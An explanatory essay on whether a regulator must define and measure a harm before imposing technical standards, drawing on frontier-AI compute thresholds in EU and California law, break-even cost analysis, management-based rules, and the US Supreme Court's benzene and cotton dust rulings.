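# Whether a regulator must define a harm and its measure before imposing technical standards

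## What a regulator may be asked to define

Safety regulation tells firms how to build, test and run things that can hurt people. Much of it consists of technical standards, such as a maximum concentration of vapour in factory air, a second cooling system for a reactor, or a test that a product must pass before sale. Regulators have often written such standards while knowing little about the injuries they hoped to prevent, and firms have often replied that the government should first define the harm and show how to measure it. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the dispute. The European Union now requires developers of the largest AI models to test them, reduce the dangers they find and protect the models against attack. California has passed its own law. Neither government has estimated how many deaths or how much loss its rules will prevent.

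May a government require AI developers to test and secure their models before it can say how many injuries this will prevent? The answer depends largely on what "define the harm" means. Someone who demands a definition may want the regulator to name the harm, choose a measure for it, or set an acceptable level. A regulator can complete one of these tasks and still be unable to complete the next.

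### Naming, measuring and accepting

In a hypothetical case, a factory glues shoe soles with a solvent, and local doctors notice that people from the gluing room are losing the feeling in their fingers. The labour inspectorate can immediately name the harm as nerve damage in workers who breathe the vapour, but it has no measure of that harm. It does not know how many workers will fall ill at a given concentration, whether the damage builds up over months or decades, or whether mild numbness should count as a case. It could still require lids on the glue vats before answering these questions.

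Ten years of records then provide a measure, the number of cases of lasting nerve damage per 1,000 workers exposed over a working life. The estimate is 20 cases at 50 parts per million of solvent in air, 4 cases at 10 parts, and 0.4 at 1 part. The inspectorate now has a harm and a measure, but before it can set a limit it must decide how much risk to accept, which more medical records won't settle. If it accepts one case in 1,000 workers, the limit is 2.5 parts per million. If it accepts one in 10,000, the limit is 0.25, which may be lower than any ventilation system can achieve.

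Engineers have standard definitions of hazard, harm and risk. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft international standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to health or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on who is exposed, whether something goes wrong, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. For example, a sealed drum of solvent is a hazard, but it carries almost no risk until someone opens it in a closed room.

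The same distinction applies to AI, where the hazard is usually a capability. A model that can help chemists design medicines may also be able to help a poisoner. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the level of risk depends on factors outside the model: how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use it, and how well society has prepared. Writers on AI policy also tend to define "harm" much more broadly than engineers do. In *The terminology of AI regulation*, Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu include psychological, ethical and political damage, such as the effect of automated news feeds on public opinion. A broader definition makes it easier to name harms but harder to count them.

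An acceptable level is different from a measure. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable" and "tolerable" risk as synonyms and tie both to the current values of society. Drafters may also weigh feasibility and cost, and should revisit the level when technology improves. Some industries set numerical levels. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between limits like these, regulators commonly ask for risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that a firm may stop spending on safety only when the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

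Figures for an acceptable level of risk are decisions about how much danger some people may impose on others. They look like engineering findings, partly because firms compare them with estimates that are. Kaminski warns in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. This happens most easily when a regulator sets an acceptable level.

### Three kinds of rule, and what each needs to know

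How much a regulator must know about a harm depends on the kind of rule it writes. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate: its planning, its actions, or the results for other people.

A performance standard sets an outcome and leaves the means to the firm. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) adopts an older analysis that divides such a standard into three parts. The requirement states the aim in words, the criterion quantifies it, and the test shows whether a firm has met the criterion. For the solvent, the requirement might be air that does not injure the gluers, the criterion 2.5 parts per million averaged over a shift, and the test a sampler clipped to a worker's collar. Montgomery and colleagues mention a joke at the US aviation regulator that the purest performance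 standard is "Be safe." No inspector could enforce that standard, because it has a requirement but no criterion or test.

The result specified in a performance standard need not be the harm itself. An inspector might measure vapour, for example, rather than nerve damage. But the result must be measurable, and there must be reason to believe that it tracks the harm. Coglianese and Lazer note that this kind of rule loses much of its advantage when results are difficult or very expensive to measure.

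To set a technology-based standard, a regulator needs to know more about factories and less about harm. The inspectorate could visit every gluing room in the country, find that the best ones keep the vapour to 6 parts per million with hoods and fans, and order the rest to match that. It would need to know what existing plants achieve and roughly what the equipment costs, but it would need to know nothing about the harm except that less vapour is better than more.

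The term "technology-based" has two meanings. Coglianese and Lazer use it for rules that prescribe particular equipment or steps, which Montgomery and colleagues call design standards. In the sense that matters for defining harm, a rule is technology-based when its strictness comes from what available or best existing technology achieves, even if it states only a numerical limit and lets firms choose how to meet it. A limit of 6 parts per million could thus be a performance standard in form and technology-based in origin. A reader cannot tell from the limit alone whether anyone estimated how many workers it would protect.

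Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and document what it does. Since 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture has required each meat plant to trace its process, identify the points at which contamination can be controlled, set its own limit for each point, monitor those limits and keep records for inspectors. Massachusetts has a weaker rule, which requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less but does not require them to follow the plan.

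This is the least demanding of the three for a regulator that knows little. Coglianese and Lazer recommend it when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and the government cannot measure results well. They assume only that the government has a general understanding of its objective, so a named aim is enough to begin. They warn that firms will probably not do anything costly to advance the public aim unless the regulator can make them take it seriously in their planning and then carry out the plan.

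Most of what governments now ask of AI developers takes this form. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for a regulator to prescribe designs or uniform tests for all of it. They write that where harms are ill-defined or even hidden, a management-based rule "may be the only practical option", because it can push firms to define those harms more clearly. The company then has to define the harm instead of the government, but the task is no easier. Their evidence that such rules reduce harm comes from toxic air pollution and food poisoning, where people could count the results afterwards.

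### Frontier models and compute thresholds

An AI law must also define whom it covers. Such laws usually target frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. That definition is too vague for a statute, because developers need to know before training starts whether the duties will apply. Legislators have therefore used a quantity that engineers can count, the amount of computation used in training.

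Training a model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that make up the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetical operations this takes. One Nvidia A100 processor running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A compute threshold is a total above which legal duties begin. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or about a week's work for 53,000 of those processors. California set its threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

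The number of operations used in training matters because of scaling laws. Across many models, more training compute has gone with lower prediction error, and lower error has tended to go with greater capability. Compute is also easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. No other available measure has all of these properties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure.

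Compute is a count of arithmetic operations. It is only loosely linked to a model's capability, and capability is only loosely linked to risk, which also depends on who has access and what defences exist. The link between risk and actual harm is loose too. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. They consider capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, a better but still imperfect proxy. In 2024 they judged that direct estimates of risk would be best in principle but were too unreliable to base decisions on.

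The first link, from compute to capability, is also weakening. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the reasons. Better algorithms reach a given capability with less computation. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a finished model, typically needs less than one per cent of the original compute. More inference, the computation a model performs while it answers, can also raise its abilities without extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference.

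Sara Hooker, a critic whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that critics misunderstand the purpose of a threshold, which should be a first filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny and leaves the choice of safeguards to later tests. This seems right up to a point. A filter can tolerate errors that would be disastrous in a safety limit, but it too fails if dangerous models come to need so little compute that they fall below the threshold. Lawmakers appear to recognize this. In the EU, a provider may rebut the presumption that its model poses a systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present one, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can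 change the threshold. California's statute, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, says that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

A developer acquires duties when its model crosses 10²⁶ operations. Crossing that threshold does not show how dangerous the model is, and nobody has yet measured a harm at that point.

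### The legal question and the policy question

Whether a regulator *must* define a harm first can be a question about law or about good judgement, and the answers can easily differ. In the week when the doctors reported numb fingers, an order for lids would probably have been unlawful, however sensible, if the statute let the inspectorate act only after finding, on evidence, that the solvent posed a significant risk at current levels. Lawyers call this precondition a threshold finding. If the statute instead required the inspectorate to impose the best controls in use anywhere, the order would have been lawful. It would have stayed lawful even if later research showed that the vapour harms nobody below 50 parts per million and the money spent on lids was wasted.

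The legal answer therefore depends on the statute and who is acting. An agency has only the powers a legislature gave it. A legislature that itself writes a duty into law needs no threshold finding unless a constitution or other higher law requires one. In the European Union, courts also ask whether a measure is proportionate to its aim.

The policy question is what a sensible regulator, or a legislature free to choose its approach, ought to do when it can name a harm but cannot yet measure it. Arguments about this weigh the drawbacks of a useless rule against those of waiting. Official preference and legal duty can also differ. Montgomery and colleagues record that American presidents have told agencies since 1993 to specify performance objectives where feasible, while some agencies' statutes may steer them towards prescribed designs. When a court strikes down a rule because a required finding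 is missing, it is interpreting one statute, and its judgment does not settle whether the next legislature should write the same condition into a law on AI.

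## Arguments for requiring a measurable harm, and the replies

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that usually favours light regulation, makes the case for defining harm first in *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024). It argues that nobody can manage a harm without being able to define it, including how it arises, detect it and design an instrument against it. The instrument must reduce the harm, produce few false alarms and few misses, and cost less than the expected loss.

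The order for lids on the glue vats would have failed this test because the inspectorate had no expected loss to compare with the price of a lid. Rules for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fail at an earlier step, defining the harm. Customers use these models in countless ways and even their developers cannot explain particular outputs, so AEI concludes that nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. On this view, the risk-management procedures in the EU's AI Act and in the voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards institute, at best lead developers to address harms that people have already experienced or can foresee.

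Only some of the arguments for requiring a measurable harm support requiring a number; the rest support requiring just a named harm and a clear instruction.

### Firms and courts need to know what a rule demands

A factory owner told only to keep the air safe doesn't know whether to buy a fan, change the glue or do nothing. She can't tell what an inspector will punish, or whether a cheaper precaution would work as well as an expensive one. If she challenges the rule, a judge has to decide whether it serves the statute's purpose, which is difficult if the agency never said what injury it meant to prevent.

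This is a good argument for naming the harm and giving reasons, but a much weaker one for measuring the harm. Firms get certainty from precise instructions, which a regulator can write without measuring anything. "Fit a lid to every vat" is a clear order, and the inspectorate could write it without knowing how many gluers develop nerve problems.

The difficulty comes when the regulator also doesn't know what to tell firms to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for frontier AI. A principle might state that AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a specified protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who is unsure which behaviour would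 serve its aim. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum, on which each requirement can have its own place and move over time.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues would start mostly with principles and write a few requirements as specific rules. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, governments would urgently build up their own expertise, and the requirements would probably become more specific with experience. This advice rests on seven assumptions. The first three are that the risks are poorly understood and change fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. The other four are that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, that regulators lack expertise and information, that regulators can still judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that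 frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

The last assumption is their answer to the factory owner, and it is plausible for the firms they have in mind. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can also pay lawyers to find out what the regulator wants. A workshop with six employees may not be able to, so the demand for certainty grows stronger as a law covers smaller firms.

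### Weighing costs against benefits nobody has measured

The cost of a safety rule is usually recorded in firms' spending, but its benefit is hard to measure because it consists of accidents that didn't happen. An official who has a precise figure for the cost and none for the benefit can convince himself that almost any rule is justified, and money that firms spend on a useless precaution is no longer available for a useful one.

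American presidents have made the comparison of costs and benefits part of federal rulemaking. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, allows an agency to adopt a regulation only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs, with the qualification that some costs and benefits are difficult to quantify. The White House's Office of Management and Budget quotes this provision in its guidance to agencies. The Department of Transportation took a similar position in April 2026. The department must either analyse costs and benefits or explain why the expected impact or the safety need makes an analysis unwarranted, according to National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026). It may adopt a rule whose estimated costs exceed its benefits if it explains why.

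The department had already relied on unquantified benefits when it defended a rule on how well drivers can see behind their cars. According to Sunstein (2024), it argued that the standard value of about $9 million per life saved might be too low, because many of the victims are very young children and the driver who kills the child may be a parent, who then has to live with it. It also cited the unusual difficulty that elderly and disabled people have in protecting themselves, and the fact that drivers would find it easier to park. The harm was well defined and the deaths were countable, but the department lacked an agreed price for some of the things it wanted to protect.

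Putting a price on everything creates a different problem, because a doubtful number can look firmer than it is. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that its practice of comparing the costs of pollution controls with the monetary value of better health had suggested more certainty than the evidence supported. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency would stop putting money values on those benefits while it considered other techniques, but would still quantify the reductions in emissions. However, readers easily take a missing number for a zero, and newspaper critics replied that the EPA now valued a human life at zero dollars.

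### What a break-even calculation can settle

Analysts can sometimes avoid both problems by working backwards. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) introduces break-even analysis to help officials when economists cannot value an important benefit. The analyst calculates how large the benefit must be to cover the rule's cost, then judges whether it is likely to be that large. The same arithmetic works when the missing figure is a probability.

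Suppose a standard costs an industry $20 million a year and halves the yearly probability of an accident that would destroy $1 billion. If that probability is *p* without the standard, the standard prevents an expected loss of $500 million × *p* each year, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 4%. If the accident would destroy $100 billion, the prevented loss exceeds the cost when *p* is above 0.04%, or one in 2,500. In general, the break-even probability is the yearly cost divided by the product of the loss and the fraction by which the standard reduces the probability.

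The calculation may settle the argument even though nobody has measured *p* in this example. If experts' guesses range from 0.5% to 10%, even the expert with the lowest guess should support the standard against a $100 billion loss. For a $1 billion loss, the experts would still disagree about whether *p* is above the 4% threshold, but a study that narrowed the range to 0.5–3% would resolve that disagreement.

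The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the loss and the effect of the standard. This table shows it for a cost of $20 million a year.

| Size of the loss | Standard removes half the probability | Standard removes a tenth | Standard removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4% | 20% | never pays |
| $10 billion | 0.4% | 2% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 0.04% | 0.2% | 2% |

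A standard that removes only a hundredth of the probability of a $1 billion loss saves at most $10 million a year, even if the accident is otherwise certain. For a new kind of safety test, the size of this reduction may be the number people know least about. To estimate it, they need some account of how the accident would happen and at what point the test would stop it. Given this calculation, AEI's demand for a theory of harm is still justified, but its demand for a measured probability is not.

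Advocates can also abuse the calculation by assuming an enormous loss. Against a $10 trillion catastrophe, the $20 million standard would repay its cost if *p* exceeded 0.0004%, or four in a million, and no expert could honestly say whether *p* is above or below that figure. Advocates cannot credit each of several standards with preventing the whole loss. A second standard that costs the same and halves the probability remaining after the first would need an original *p* above 8% to repay its cost against a $1 billion loss. In this arithmetic, a tiny chance of ruin is equivalent to a modest certain loss, but someone who would pay extra to avoid ruin would accept the standard at a lower probability.

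OMB's Circular A-4, the federal guide to regulatory analysis, recommends a "threshold", or break-even, analysis when benefits or costs that an agency cannot quantify are likely to be important. The agency should ask how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. The result is an aid to judgement and does not oblige the agency to adopt or drop the rule. This guidance is in the 2003 text, which *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that OMB reinstated in February 2025 when it rescinded the 2023 version.

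For rules with an economic impact above $1 billion, the 2003 Circular also calls for a formal analysis of probabilities, as OMB explained in a memo to agencies. A federal agency proposing an AI standard above that threshold would therefore have to give both the break-even figure and its uncertainty about the probability itself, however rough the estimates. The Circular applies only to federal agencies, not to California's legislature or the European Union.

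Sometimes nobody can estimate the probability even roughly. AEI calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and relaxes its test for such cases. Where neither the outcomes nor their probabilities are well understood, it recommends comparing the worst case of releasing a technology with the worst case of withholding it, including the lost benefits. It concedes that someone must eventually make a judgement. If a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability, the time to prevent a release is when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent.

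That is a large concession, because frontier AI laws are mostly about possible catastrophes of unknown probability. The post applies it to blocking a release, which is a far heavier intervention than a duty to run tests or guard a model against theft. It would be strange to require a measured probability for the $20 million standard but not for a ban. A defender of the stricter test could answer that bans are rare and conspicuous, while small requirements accumulate unnoticed. But that is a reason to count their combined cost, which governments can do without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. AI researchers disagree on the separate question of how long it is prudent to wait.

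### Telling whether a rule worked

If the factory owners ask for repeal ten years after the inspectorate orders lids, and nobody counted cases of nerve damage before or after the order, nobody can say whether the lids helped. The rule may then survive through inertia, or its fate may depend on which side has the better lobbyists. None of the replies fully answers this argument.

The most useful partial reply comes from industries such as food processing, where firms differ and results are hard to monitor. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based rules for these industries. Meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but perishable meat sometimes had to leave the plant before the results came back, and contamination could vary within a single batch. Plants also differed greatly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found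 that even among juice makers, no two used the same source of ingredients or the same technique. Coglianese and Lazer argue that firms in such an industry can foresee failures that a visiting inspector would miss.

The US government could nevertheless measure results across the country. After the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to analyse and control their own hazards, the prevalence of *Salmonella* in its samples fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria that health authorities track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. So a measure that is too slow or costly to enforce against each plant may still be good enough to evaluate the whole programme.

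The evidence on industrial safety is weaker. After a 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required firms that handle highly hazardous chemicals to work out what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and audit their compliance every three years. No laboratory test can show that a plant handles chemicals safely, and accidents at any one plant are rare. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the agency adopted its rule only halfway through that period.

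Coglianese and Lazer warn that these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. For example, Massachusetts credited its planning law with part of an 87% reduction in toxic emissions, yet many neighbouring states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

In all these programmes, the harm occurred often enough somewhere for people to count it. That is much harder with a rare catastrophe. If the standard in the break-even example cuts the yearly probability of disaster from 4% to 2%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 82%, compared with 66% without the standard. A decade without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the standard worked, and one disaster would not show that it had failed. A legislature can make such a rule expire unless somebody renews it, but whoever argues for renewal would still have to rely on indirect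 evidence, such as whether tests found faults that developers then repaired.

### Plans that exist only on paper

Under management-based rules, a firm can write an excellent plan and carry on as before. This weakness matters especially when nobody can measure the result. In the early years of the seafood programme, FDA inspectors visited each processor once a year and examined a single product line. In about half of these visits the line was not running, so the inspectors could review only the paperwork. Three years after the programme began, most processors still had plans that broke the FDA's rule.

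The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant and did little better. They could check whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the training to judge the plan itself. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44 and incomplete hazard analyses in 42. *Salmonella* fell in the same period, but the figures don't show whether the incomplete plans helped or something else did.

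Firms may also have financial reasons to plan badly, which Coglianese and Lazer illustrate with a calculation. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that analysing its operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The analysis has an expected value of $100,000, so the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. If there is also a 10% chance that the analysis will uncover a danger that the regulator will force the firm to correct, at a cost of $2 million, the expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm would rather not do the analysis. If the law requires it anyway, the firm has an incentive to do it carelessly or to leave the worst findings out of the file.

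If the government punishes firms only for failing to carry out their plans, it can discourage them from making good ones. To enforce the planning as well, the government needs people who can tell a serious analysis from a superficial one. It can rely on outside auditors, but they may be lenient if the firm chooses and pays them.

In their advice on frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules. In the meat plants, regulators could do neither very well. The rest of the advice therefore depends on regulators building expertise urgently, as Schuett and colleagues also recommend. A government that adopts broad principles without hiring experts will probably collect many documents that it cannot evaluate.

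### Discretion

In *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (2023), Susan Dudley, a specialist in regulation at George Washington University, defends the requirement as a restraint on officials. She points out that Executive Order 12866 makes an agency first identify the problem it wants to solve and assess its significance. Without this step, she argues, special interests may drive regulation, and an agency with a single mission may overlook everything else society values. The US Supreme Court's 1980 benzene ruling, which required a finding of significant risk, reflected a similar concern about unlimited power.

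Her argument has most force against a statute that lets an agency require whatever is necessary for safety, because such an agency could regulate almost anything by imagining an injury. But a measure restrains officials less than one might expect, since they can also change how much risk they accept. Even with ten years of records on numb fingers, the inspectorate could make its limit ten times stricter by accepting less risk. The EPA also changed how it presented the benefits of clean air, though the Clean Air Act had not changed.

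A legislature can restrain an agency more directly by specifying who must do what. If a statute orders every developer above a compute threshold to test its models and publish the results, and sets the penalty, the agency has little left to decide, even if nobody has measured the harm. This approach works less well for a law built on broad principles, because somebody must then decide what counts as adequate. Under a management-based rule, the firm makes that decision first, and an inspector then decides whether to accept it.

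Coglianese and Lazer warn that if the criteria for a plan under that arrangement are vague, inspectors may enforce them arbitrarily, or may grow close to the firms and read every ambiguity in their favour. They also warn that very detailed criteria take away firms' freedom to find their own solutions, which was the reason for choosing this kind of rule. The FDA tried to avoid both problems by keeping its binding food-safety rules general and publishing detailed guidance that firms could ignore if they showed that their own methods were equally safe. But firms may come to treat the guidance as compulsory, in which case the agency will in effect have written detailed rules without having to defend them as rules.

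## The US benzene limit and the finding of significant risk

Between 1967 and 1973, 26 Turkish shoe workers who used solvents rich in benzene contracted leukaemia. That was about 13 cases per 100,000 workers, compared with an expected 6. The air in such workshops contained 150 to 650 parts per million (ppm) of benzene. American law already limited workers' exposure to 10 ppm. When the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tried to cut the limit to 1 ppm, it could identify the harm but had no measure of it at such low concentrations. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit because OSHA had not made the required threshold finding of significant risk.

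### A limit without a risk estimate

OSHA had taken the 10 ppm limit from a private standards body in 1971. Five years later its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), called the link between benzene and leukaemia conclusive and recommended 1 ppm. NIOSH had first chosen that number for vinyl chloride, because it was roughly the lowest concentration that simple instruments could detect. A limit of 1 ppm was also above the benzene level in ordinary outdoor air, which reached 0.5 ppm in some places.

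Two studies seemed to show leukaemia at low benzene exposures. NIOSH found seven leukaemia deaths, against an expected 1.4, among 748 people who had worked at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. Its interim report put their exposure at no more than 15 ppm, based on a 1946 inspection of one factory. But five of the seven had worked at the other factory, where a 1948 survey had found well over 100 ppm, and up to 1,000 in places. The Dow Chemical Company found three deaths, against an expected 0.2, among 594 workers. The three who died had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. Dow's researchers declined to attribute the deaths to benzene, because all three workers had probably handled other suspect chemicals and nobody in the more heavily exposed groups had died of leukaemia.

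OSHA's policy on carcinogens made these weaknesses almost irrelevant. Unless someone proved that a carcinogen had a safe level, the agency presumed that it had none and set the limit as low as industry could achieve and remain viable. When OSHA invited comments on its proposal, it asked whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

An industry witness drew a dose-response curve, which shows how the risk of disease changes with exposure, and calculated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA answered that the exposure data were too poor for such a curve, and that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case. It issued the rule in February 1978.

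OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment, plus operating costs of around $200 million in the first year and $34 million in each later year. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. The first-year cost per protected worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in refineries that produced benzene. The rule did not cover 795,000 service-station employees, who handled petrol containing up to 2% benzene.

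OSHA had in effect written a technology-based standard, and the justices had to decide whether Congress had authorised it to do so.

### From "safe" to "significant risk"

Five of the nine justices voted against OSHA, but no more than four agreed on the reasons. John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, called a plurality opinion because it lacked a majority. *The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law journal comment published soon afterwards, called it "lengthy and confusing", though the opinion's central argument is fairly short.

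The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 defines a standard as a requirement "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a new rule is needed to make a workplace safe only if the workplace is already unsafe. He took "unsafe" to mean that workers face a significant risk of harm, because people don't call driving or breathing city air unsafe even though both carry some risk. Before issuing any permanent standard, OSHA therefore had to find that a significant risk existed and that a change in practices would remove or reduce it.

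OSHA had relied on another provision, which directs it to set the standard for toxic materials that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee will suffer material impairment of health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. OSHA thought this required the lowest feasible exposure limit. Stevens treated the provision as a second step, which applied only after OSHA had found a significant risk.

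Stevens worried about how far OSHA's reading of the statute would extend. NIOSH had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens. If any dose of a carcinogen counted as dangerous, OSHA could order costly controls on one after another, however small the risk. Stevens added that OSHA did not apply its own theory consistently. It excused employers from regular monitoring and medical examinations where benzene was below 0.5 ppm, even though some workers exposed at those levels would also be in danger if no level was safe.

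Stevens used two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling the vapour of petrol with 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide, in the first instance, where between them a risk becomes significant.

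OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. But Stevens wrote that this requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability, reach scientific certainty or wait for workers to die. It could make cautious assumptions, as long as reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, to check whether the limit was low enough.

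The opinion thus treats measuring a harm differently from setting its acceptable level. OSHA needs substantial evidence of how large the risk is, but Stevens conceded that calling a risk significant is largely a policy decision. Only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. One of them, Chief Justice Warren Burger, wrote separately that the risk must be "quantified sufficiently" for OSHA to explain why it is significant, and admitted that this was difficult to define precisely.

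### Costs, delegation and missing data

Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed a threshold finding, but he was more willing than Stevens to accept that the agency had tried to make one. He thought expert opinion could support the finding if no known method gave a reasonable estimate. He also wanted the cost of a standard to bear a reasonable relation to its expected benefits, because thousands of substances might pose significant risks and an industry that exhausted its resources on one would be less able to deal with the rest. OSHA had declared the cost of the benzene rule justified without explaining how it had weighed that cost against the benefit.

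William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote on constitutional grounds. Congress, he argued, had avoided a hard choice between statistical lives and industrial resources by telling OSHA to protect workers "to the extent feasible". He called the feasibility requirement a "legislative mirage" that each member of Congress could interpret as he liked. OSHA had refused to set a lower limit for some industries because different limits would be awkward to administer. If administrative difficulty could make a limit infeasible, Rehnquist thought, OSHA could reject a stricter limit for any reason. He would have struck down the provision for every substance without an attainable safe level and left the choice to Congress.

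Thurgood Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, focused on why the data were missing. Benzene can take from two to more than twenty years to cause leukaemia. The 10 ppm limit was only a few years old, and employers had kept few records of earlier exposure. Researchers therefore could not compare workers exposed to 10 ppm over a whole career with those exposed to 1 ppm, and would not be able to for a long time. Scientists had also failed to induce leukaemia in laboratory animals with benzene, so they could not use animal data, the usual substitute for human data.

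Marshall argued that if the Court really wanted a number, OSHA would have to either do nothing or "deceive the public" with a figure built on arbitrary assumptions. Workers would meanwhile bear the burden of medical uncertainty under a law Congress had passed to protect them. He also objected that "reasonably necessary or appropriate" is a stock phrase in American statutes, and that courts had never let it override a more specific instruction.

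Stevens had the stronger argument on one point. He pointed out that OSHA had tried and failed to estimate the risk, but had also rejected the industry's curve because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. He might have accepted a rough estimate if OSHA had stated the doubtful assumptions behind it. Marshall recognised this and said that, on the more generous reading, OSHA could review the same evidence, declare the risk significant and issue the same rule again. He saw little purpose in making it do so.

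OSHA's ban on skin contact with benzene is a better example of why a regulator should gather evidence first. Old studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through skin, and an expert testified that a simple test could settle the question. OSHA imposed the ban without running the test, although tyre makers protested that workers could not wear gloves for some operations. The appeals court held that OSHA should have obtained the information first. The Supreme Court struck down the ban for lack of a significant-risk finding and did not decide that point. When a simple test would show whether a danger exists, the case for acting without it is weak. No such test was available for the risk of leukaemia at 10 ppm, where a direct answer might have taken decades.

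### Cotton dust and the second benzene limit

The benzene ruling left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court considered that question a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), a challenge to OSHA's limits on cotton dust. The dust causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease that had affected as many as 30% of workers in the carding and spinning rooms of some mills. The textile companies wanted a cost-benefit test. The Secretary of Labor and the unions replied that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it ordered the most protective feasible standard.

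The Court agreed with the Secretary and largely upheld the limits. It read "feasible" to mean capable of being done, so once OSHA had found a significant risk from a toxic material, it had to reduce that risk as far as technology and the industry's finances allowed. The Court did not adopt Powell's test for this provision. OSHA must have some idea of how large a risk is, but it does not have to show that reducing the risk is worth the money.

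Meanwhile, scientists were producing the measure for benzene that OSHA had called impossible. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) estimated each worker's exposure from old air samples, interpolating where samples were missing. It expressed total exposure in ppm-years, so 45 years at 10 ppm would count as 450 and 45 years at 1 ppm as 45. Workers with less than 40 ppm-years died of leukaemia at about the normal rate. The rate was roughly three times normal between 40 and 199 ppm-years, and 66 times normal in the most heavily exposed group.

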